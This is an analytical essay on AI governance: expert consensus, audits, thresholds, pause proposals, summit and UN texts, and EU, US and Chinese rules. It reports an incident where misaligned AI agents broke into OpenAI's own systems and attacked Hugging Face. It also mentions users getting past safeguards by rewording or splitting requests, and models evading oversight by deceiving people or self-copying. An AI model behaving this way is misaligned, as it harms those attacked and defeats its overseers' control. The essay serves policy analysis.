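The contributors to the Singapore Consensus want very different things. Its steering committee includes Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to ban superintelligence, and Chris Meserole, who represents the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another contributor, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, called in November for a pause in training frontier models, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*.

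All three can support better tests of whether people can control a model. Someone who favours a ban may expect the tests to reveal danger, while a company may expect them to show that its product is safe. Neither has to give anything up before the results arrive. Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals can also share much of this work without losing much competitive advantage, just as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety.

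A requirement forces people to settle questions that a research agenda can leave open. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises novices' success at a laboratory task from 5% to 10%. Scientists with opposite politics can accept that result, but whether the developer may release the model also depends on how bad an attack would be, how much the model helps medical research, and whether a rival will soon release something similar. Someone also has to enforce the requirement, by checking compliance and punishing violations, and it may cost the company a great deal of money.

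The Singapore document avoids these disputes by design. It describes itself as "not a policy document" and excludes research on AI policy, so part of the agreement comes from leaving out the most divisive questions. It does acknowledge the limits of research, stating that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. On AI-generated child abuse imagery, it describes the science as fairly mature and says the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards.

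### Incident reporting and layered safeguards

Shared incident reporting recurs throughout the Singapore agenda, and the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues rated it highly. It appeals because people who disagree about future risks can all learn from past failures, and because it restricts developers very little. There is no good measure of how far experts agree on the details, such as what a company must report and to whom. These details matter a lot. For example, a rule that covered only harm to outsiders would not have covered the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

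Bengio and colleagues compare layered safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection. A developer might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and watch for suspicious users. Adding layers helps much less when they share a weakness. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same requests, one in ten does.

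The evidence on individual safeguards is mixed. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on them succeeded less often than a year earlier, but still fairly often. Users could sometimes get a forbidden answer by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. Content filters worked well against accidental harm and much misuse, though some attacks defeated them. Methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge were fragile and could damage its other abilities. Layering safeguards also helps less with what Bengio and colleagues call systemic risks, such as job losses, which can happen even when products work as intended.

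In 2025, 12 companies published or updated Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will use such safeguards. Many contain if-then commitments to add safeguards if a model develops a dangerous capability, as Anthropic's policy on biological weapons does. Bengio and colleagues consider the frameworks the most detailed voluntary form of risk management in use, but found their effectiveness uncertain. Unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, the frameworks typically set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and they pay less attention to surveillance and sexual deepfakes. Outsiders had done little to check whether companies followed them. A study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

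### Independent audits

That record is the main argument for audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They argue that publishing more information would not be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some details secret and outsiders may lack the expertise to interpret the rest.

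Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a starting point for every frontier developer. They want the leading companies to soon reach level 2, where auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

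Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover a company's internal systems and the way it makes safety decisions, as well as its public products. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, which an audit limited to OpenAI's public products would not have covered. They also want auditors to update their findings when systems change, since a conclusion can become misleading within days.

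Auditing has strong support in principle. Casper and Mindermann report a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows better scrutiny. Industry has also moved toward auditing, at least in writing. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

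In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, the kind some bank supervisors have. He also asked governments to require the same of other developers. By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

It is harder to measure how far experts agree on who should pay auditors, how much auditors may publish and whether audits should be compulsory. An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest looking for other ways to pay auditors and creating a body that can withdraw their accreditation. Their proposal has dozens of co-authors, including Bengio, Casper and Mindermann, but they do not necessarily all endorse every claim in it.

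### Binding thresholds and licensing

A binding threshold is a level of capability or risk at which the law requires a developer to do something, such as add safeguards or withhold a model. Under licensing, the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. No good survey shows how many experts support either. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 56% were more concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. This suggests that many experts support regulation, but it doesn't show which kind they support.

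Companies already accept some thresholds in principle. Bengio and colleagues describe an OpenAI framework under which the company would halt development of a model with "critical" capabilities until its safeguards met the required standard. But the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and outsiders have no established way to validate its decision to accept a risk before release. Casper and Mindermann add that some companies have revised their frameworks after crossing earlier thresholds. Better evidence may justify a revision, but a limit offers little protection if the company can move it when keeping to it becomes expensive.

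In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures, including Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that must never be allowed. The call assumes that some harms would be too severe or irreversible to learn from afterwards, and that control will become harder as systems improve. It also requires defining forbidden behaviours clearly enough to detect them. Bengio and colleagues note that red lines are hard to agree on and enforce.

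Amodei has also moved towards binding rules. In June 2026 he argued that governments should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes laws covering risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and the overall pace of development. He would let US states adopt stricter rules in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

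A leading company's support for such rules is informative because they would restrict its own work, though they could also burden smaller rivals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason for public bodies to set the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are wrong.

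### Slowing or halting development

Proposals to slow AI now have supporters inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their request depends on the premise that AI could become dangerous faster than safety work can keep up, and that no company can risk slowing down alone.

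Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. A company that continues can take customers from a rival that slows, and avoids falling behind a rival that continues. Each therefore does better by continuing whatever its rival does, so both end up racing. An enforceable agreement removes the advantage of continuing. The earlier *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume after analysing them. This depends on tests detecting the danger in time.

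Amodei wants to slow AI progress for two reasons. He believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He rejects a full halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

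Both premises can be questioned. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts about Anthropic's earlier warning of self-improvement. The damage forecast is Amodei's own estimate, and the incident caused little economic harm. But if he is right about the speed, waiting for a more damaging incident would use up much of the time he wants to gain.

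In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bengio also signed it. Its premise is that companies could soon build systems that outperform people at nearly all mental tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to control them. The ban would put the burden of proof on developers. Because experts disagree so widely about the risk, it could last a very long time, which its supporters may consider reasonable.

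Opponents also raise practical objections. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told the November panel with Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". Monitoring large data centres would be less intrusive, and the Singapore agenda includes research on hardware that could prove compliance without revealing company secrets. But a ban would need wider monitoring if developers learned to train powerful models with much less equipment.

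The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has asked what a pause would be for and argued that an immediate halt could increase the risk of an AI takeover, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). Amodei partly answers Patel's question. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that researchers have plenty to study in current models.

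Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, argued that companies should pause progress on AI algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. He was speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by Patel (2026). Otherwise, he said, China could steal them, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. His argument depends on timing, and he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

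Disagreement about timing only partly explains disagreement about whether to pause AI development. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind discuss whether AI could improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. The answer depends on whether better AI can keep finding large improvements without much more computing power or data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks people will probably lose control unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil puts it at 10–20% and thinks it is too early to pause.

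Even Erdil's figure is high for an event of that size, and Patel writes that the two agreed society needs a serious plan in either case. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. The remaining dispute is partly about when a pause would be most useful. One reason to wait, given in the episode's subtitle, is that "if we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

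By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who both contributed to the International AI Safety Report, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They think this would give society time to adapt and make better defences more useful than restrictions on who can build powerful models. They argue that such restrictions are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies. They would also put many defences outside the model. For example, an email provider can look for signs of fraud, while an AI system writing an email often lacks the information to detect the sender's intent.

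Experts accept the need for resilience, which the Singapore contributors made one of their four areas, but they disagree about whether it can replace limits on development. The Hugging Face incident gives each side some support. The agents did damage before any institution had adopted them, which weakens the argument from slow adoption, but better security could have stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is most convincing for harms such as fraud, where defenders can learn from each attempt, and much less convincing for an engineered pandemic, which could kill many people before the defences were ready.

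## What governments have agreed since 2023

By May 2024, six months after the first AI summit, governments had signed texts that named cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and AI systems that evade human oversight. They have added almost no obligations since. None of the summit texts requires a developer to test a model or a government to block a dangerous one. Most binding rules come from domestic and EU law, and the EU, the United States and China have written very different ones.

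| Forum | Who signed | Risks named | What it obliges anyone to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Misuse and problems of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology; disinformation | Nothing binding; an agenda for shared research and national policies |
| Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Risks in general | Nothing binding; an intention to link AI safety institutes |
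| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | Nothing binding; a plan to propose risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and regional blocs, including China and India but not the US or UK | Unreliable information, market concentration, effects on work, energy use | Nothing binding |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | Security and trust, in general terms | Nothing binding; voluntary initiatives |
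| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026 | Nobody; 163 delegations attended and the co-chairs wrote a summary | Harm to children and human rights; unequal access | Nothing binding; more talks in 2027 |

### Bletchley and Seoul: the risks become specific

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier AI making disinformation worse. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control". The four risks that the EU's drafters later singled out all appear, at least in outline, in this text, which both the United States and China accepted.

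The signatories promised much less than they acknowledged. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which led to the International AI Safety Report. They also agreed to develop policies in their own countries, which could differ according to "national circumstances". They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

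Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in South Korea described two of the dangers much more precisely. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) says that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, which is close to what researchers now call uplift. It says the same of a model that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

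The ministers also planned to work out thresholds, meaning levels at which a model's risk would be severe without safeguards. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said that nations had "signed up to developing proposals", but the ministers themselves stated only "the ambition of developing proposals" in time for the next summit, in Paris.

Nearly the same governments signed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Brazil, China and Ireland signed only the first, and Mexico and New Zealand signed only the second. Ireland's absence from the Seoul statement matters little, since the EU signed it, but China's matters more because Chinese companies build some of the most capable models. According to Access Partnership, a consultancy, China took part in the Seoul discussions but did not sign. This doesn't show that China objected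 to thresholds as such, and it had already signed the Bletchley declaration, which covers the same dangers.

An even smaller group, ten countries and the EU, signed the leaders' declaration the day before, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories supported a network of AI safety institutes and took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Companies have since set thresholds in those frameworks, but governments have not agreed on any of their own at a summit.

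### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, less detail

The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from the AI Action Summit in Paris, shifted the focus from safety to jobs, energy, competition and access to AI. Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep addressing the risks to reliable information, but they adopted no thresholds for severe risk. They also restricted the statement to civil uses of AI.

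CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 signatories to the summit's statement, including regional blocs, though other published counts differ slightly. China, India and France signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateral action and inclusivity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Because the two governments had nearly opposite reasons for not signing, a refusal to sign is poor evidence of what a government thinks about the risks.

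The United States and the United Kingdom, which had declined to sign the Paris statement, both signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, as did China. The declaration covers access to computing power, economic growth, skills, the use of AI in science, and secure and trustworthy AI. Its initiatives are voluntary. Governments had been much more specific about weapons and human oversight in Seoul, almost two years earlier. The second International AI Safety Report came out the same month as the New Delhi declaration, so the signatories had a current scientific account of those dangers available to them.

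### The votes at the UN

The summits are invitation-only, and each host decides what to discuss, whereas every UN member state has a seat in the General Assembly. On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating both the scientific panel and the annual Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Consensus means that no state insisted on a vote, though some may not have been keen on the idea.

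The disagreement became public in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and argued that the UN should not dictate AI governance. The panel had not yet written anything, so the objection was to the UN's role more than to any scientific claim.

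The vote shows broad political support for the panel, though not for its findings, and 72 of the 193 member states took no part.

### What the first Dialogue settled

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue is a discussion forum and will not produce binding outputs. Its main written result is an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September.

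The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build countries' capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
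- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular must protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring them together.

These headings do not include cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control, although the scientific panel presented its preliminary report to the same meeting. Delegates from most countries had more pressing concerns, above all whether they would get access to the technology. The timing also explains a little of the omission, since the Dialogue ended on 7 July, the day OpenAI approved the restart of the tests in which its agents went on to attack Hugging Face. But the panel's report already covered agents that violated instructions, and governments had been signing texts about such dangers since 2023.

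Even the four areas are less firmly agreed than they look, because they are the co-chairs' reading of the discussion, not a text that states negotiated. On human rights, for example, *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations made in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. States can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, so the co-chairs may be right that nobody objects to the principle. But the scholars argue persuasively that states don't share it as a starting point for rules. They found more agreement on access to AI, and very little on where states should deal with AI's dangers to peace and security.

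The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on what AI governance should cover, which problems should come first and what form its institutions should take, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes.

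Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing governance initiatives. This modest step would avoid some of the disputes above. A separate research group has suggested shared formats for incident reports and common procedures for a crisis, which would fit this approach well. They would let a government learn of a failure elsewhere without first having to agree on how dangerous AI is.

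For the second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, the co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have the harder task of holding negotiations between governments on "common understandings on priority areas". The results will feed into a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that universal membership makes the process legitimate but makes substantive agreement harder.

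### September 2026: louder warnings, no new commitments

The Hugging Face break-in changed what leaders discussed at the UN that autumn. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Bengio asked for international cooperation against catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, adds that he wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also asked for incident reporting and common standards. Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. No state took on a duty as a result of these proposals from a scientist and two company heads.

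Some governments want to go further than the companies. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI and described a common legal framework as "long overdue", according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Pakistan supported calls to pace the development of frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A country can accept the safety argument and still fear the remedy, because if the leading countries slow down by restricting who may build or use powerful models, countries without such models may never catch up.

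The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature in 2024. Countries outside Europe may join. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not weapons or the control of frontier models. Eleven non-member states, none of them African, helped to negotiate it.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have agreed on very little. In November 2024 their presidents affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, though their officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. The presidents' September 2026 summit ended without a binding agreement on AI.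 *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article for a small trade outlet, says the only concrete result was a promise to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other about incidents. Such a channel would be useful in a crisis even if the two sides never agreed on limits.

### Rules in the EU

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers to address some of the risks named in the summit texts. It sets extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine developers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover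 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice, which specifies four risks, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign must still obey the Act. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Code generally calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the company can't find anyone qualified.

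How far these rules reach beyond Europe is disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises both sides. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the detailed risk documents only for Europe, which costs little because the expensive part is building the model. The other side argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a different version for each market would be expensive and developers will follow the European standard worldwide. The second argument holds well for changes made in training, since everyone who uses the model gets them, but less well for filters and account checks, which a company can switch off country by country.

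Enforcement is also uncertain. Schwab and colleagues cite Anton Leicht, a critic of this approach, who argues that the EU has repeatedly delayed implementing the Act and that enforcing it against American developers is politically fragile. If regulators are afraid to impose fines, the threat of them will not change much about how companies test their models.

### Rules in the United States and China

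The US government has relied on executive action and informal pressure. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare describes the outcome as a licensing system in practice.

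This is a stronger intervention than anything the EU has publicly done to a frontier model, and it took days rather than years. But outsiders can't tell what standard the government applied. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Without that information, developers can't plan for the rules, and the public can't tell whether officials withheld a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump in September leaves much of the checking to the companies. The dispute in December over the NSA's reported request for a pause in cryptography research showed the same lack of openness.

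American states have passed firmer rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and imposes duties concerning "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Schwab and colleagues note that neither term has a direct counterpart in EU law. A company could therefore have to report an event in California but not in the EU, or the reverse. Neither regime requires companies to report near misses, which often reveal a weakness before it causes harm.

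China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers a public chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, and since September 2025 it has had to label AI-generated content. These rules let officials check a chatbot before release, a power Western regulators mostly lack, but the rules focus on what a chatbot tells the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the risks of spreading weapons knowledge and losing human control of AI, but it is guidance with no penalties of its own.

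China favours new international institutions in which developing countries have a larger voice. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. It also promotes its open models to other countries, which appeals to governments that worry others could restrict their access to AI. The US government has resisted giving international bodies authority over AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) cites the 2026 meetings as evidence that the two countries' positions are moving further apart.

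The EU, the United States and China treat a model that could help a novice with a biological weapon very differently. In the EU, the developer must assess that danger and keep a record that a regulator can demand. In the United States, federal officials may examine the model and put pressure on the company, using criteria they haven't published. In China, the authorities check the public service before launch, mainly for its content. All three have signed a declaration that names biotechnology as a special concern.

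### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Most countries have to govern AI models built elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues studied 20 of these jurisdictions, including the EU, using laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills up to 30 July 2026. They broke each document into provisions (individual duties, powers or prohibitions) and sorted these into four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no provisions in an area, so that readers would know they had checked.

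Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, and 11 have them in all four, but the provisions themselves are less alike. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and only five jurisdictions have more than one provision in every area. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The evaluation provisions show most clearly how little outside checking there is. Of the 136 provisions, 90 (66%) record self-assessment, in which a company judges its own system, and only 30 (22%) allow evaluation by an independent third party. Even the 22% may overstate the amount of outside checking, because a provision can allow an outside evaluator without requiring one. Two countries could therefore both have a rule on "evaluation", and appear in a comparison to have converged, even if only the companies' own employees examine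 the models in both.

Self-assessment can work when a regulator is able to check the results and act on them. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and this works tolerably well because the regulator can buy a car, test it and order a recall. For AI, Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacks the power to act on what it finds, and that four in five of the institutions involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI was a subject of regulation. A financial supervisor, for example, can question a bank about the chatbot it uses but may have no authority over the foreign company that trained the model.

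Prohibitions have a similar weakness, because they address what a person does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI to make a weapon is easy to agree on, but authorities can enforce it only after someone has tried, which may be too late.

The counts come from a working paper and do not weight provisions by importance. A sentence in a strategy document and an article of the EU's AI Act each count as one provision, although the article may matter more than dozens of such sentences. The counts also cover only what governments have written down, not how companies behave. A developer may hire outside evaluators where no law requires it, as Anthropic has done, or fail to hire them where a law does. Some of the most demanding proposals, including Kenya's and Nigeria's, were still drafts, so the share of binding rules could rise quickly.

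Leicht doubts that governments that host no frontier developer should try to regulate one, because they have little leverage over it. He argues that they would do better to govern how people and firms use the models. That is sensible advice for a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's chatbot, but it helps less with a flaw in the model itself, which every user inherits and the developer is best placed to find. Schwab and colleagues think that countries can close some of the gaps on their own, without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit. A government could, for instance, refuse to buy a model for public services until an independent evaluator has examined it. That would require enough qualified evaluators, but no treaty or authority over a foreign company.

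## Why agreement on responses trails agreement on risks

Governments have named the main dangers of advanced AI but agreed on almost no joint limits. This may be because the agreement about risks is shallower than it looks, scientific bodies are not allowed to recommend policies, acting early and acting late both have drawbacks, competitors lose out if they hold back alone, or states differ in their values and in their ability to test models. Each explanation predicts something different, so we can test them against the record.

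### Shared labels

If governments agreed only on the names of the risks, we would expect them to agree on responses once they defined a danger precisely. We would also expect people who disagree about the size of that danger to rarely want the same measures.

Disagreement about the risk itself explains fairly well why agreement on responses to loss of control lags, because the assessments define loss of control differently and experts' estimates of it vary enormously. The same explanation fits biological and chemical weapons badly. Ministers in Seoul described that danger quite precisely, but governments still haven't agreed on the thresholds the ministers planned.

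People who disagree about the size of a risk can also agree on how to measure it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on the role of a leading AI conference, gives the example of open models. Experts broadly accept that the right measure is "marginal" risk, the danger that openness adds to what already exists, although they disagree about how large it is. Shared labels therefore hide some real disputes, but they are probably not the main obstacle to agreement on responses.

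### Limits on what scientists may recommend

Even people who are free to recommend responses disagree about them, which suggests that the ban on recommendations is not what holds back agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals from such people, most of whom already think the danger is serious. Most of the proposals would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, but the thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some of the writers want a treaty, while others consider one infeasible for now and prefer voluntary standards.

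Experts also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, though they concede that developers can't yet explain how their systems reach conclusions.

The IPCC is also barred from recommending policies, yet governments have adopted climate treaties, so this restriction explains little of the delay in agreeing on responses. Scientists can compare how well different measures work without choosing one, and the AI assessments could do more of this than they have so far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among the possible subjects of its future briefs.

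### Two governments with the same estimate of the risk

Because of the evidence dilemma, governments can agree completely about a risk and still make opposite choices.

Suppose two governments both think a new type of model has a 10% chance of causing $100 billion in damage. They are considering a rule that requires independent testing before release, but they disagree about how much of the risk it would remove and about the cost of delaying useful products.

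| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected damage without the rule | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Share of the risk that the rule removes | Half | A tenth |
| Expected damage avoided | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of the rule | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Net benefit | $3 billion | −$3 billion |

Government A adopts the rule and Government B rejects it. The example assumes that both care only about average financial losses. A government that especially feared disasters would pay more to avoid one.

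Better evidence about the danger would do little to persuade Government B to adopt the rule. A rule that removes a tenth of the risk would be worth $4 billion to Government B only if it put the chance of harm above 40%, four times its present estimate. Government B would still reject the rule if it accepted Government A's estimate of the cost. But if it believed that the rule removes half the risk, it would adopt it even at a cost of $4 billion.

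If this explanation is right, cheap measures should win agreement before expensive ones, and surveys and joint statements of experts roughly fit that pattern. It doesn't explain why governments still have no shared system for reporting AI incidents, even though one would cost them little.

### Two developers who would both rather wait

Competition may explain why even measures that both sides want don't happen. Suppose two developers, X and Y, face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can either spend six months on extra safety work or release a model now. The table shows each developer's profit in billions of dollars, minus its expected losses from accidents.

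| | Y waits | Y releases now |
|---|---|---|
| X waits | X earns 6, Y earns 6 | X earns 1, Y earns 8 |
| X releases now | X earns 8, Y earns 1 | X earns 3, Y earns 3 |

X and Y would each earn $6 billion if both waited and $3 billion if both released, so they both prefer waiting together. But if Y waits, X earns $8 billion by releasing and $6 billion by waiting. If Y releases, X earns $3 billion by releasing and $1 billion by waiting. X therefore releases no matter what it expects Y to do, and Y reasons the same way.

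The example assumes that the developers choose once, at the same time, and cannot make a binding promise. A fine of more than $2 billion for releasing early, if it were certain to be imposed, would make waiting the better choice for both. If regulators caught only half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion, which is too little to change the outcome here. If the developers faced the same choice many times and could observe each other, they might both wait even without a fine, because a developer that released early could no longer count on its rival to wait in later rounds.

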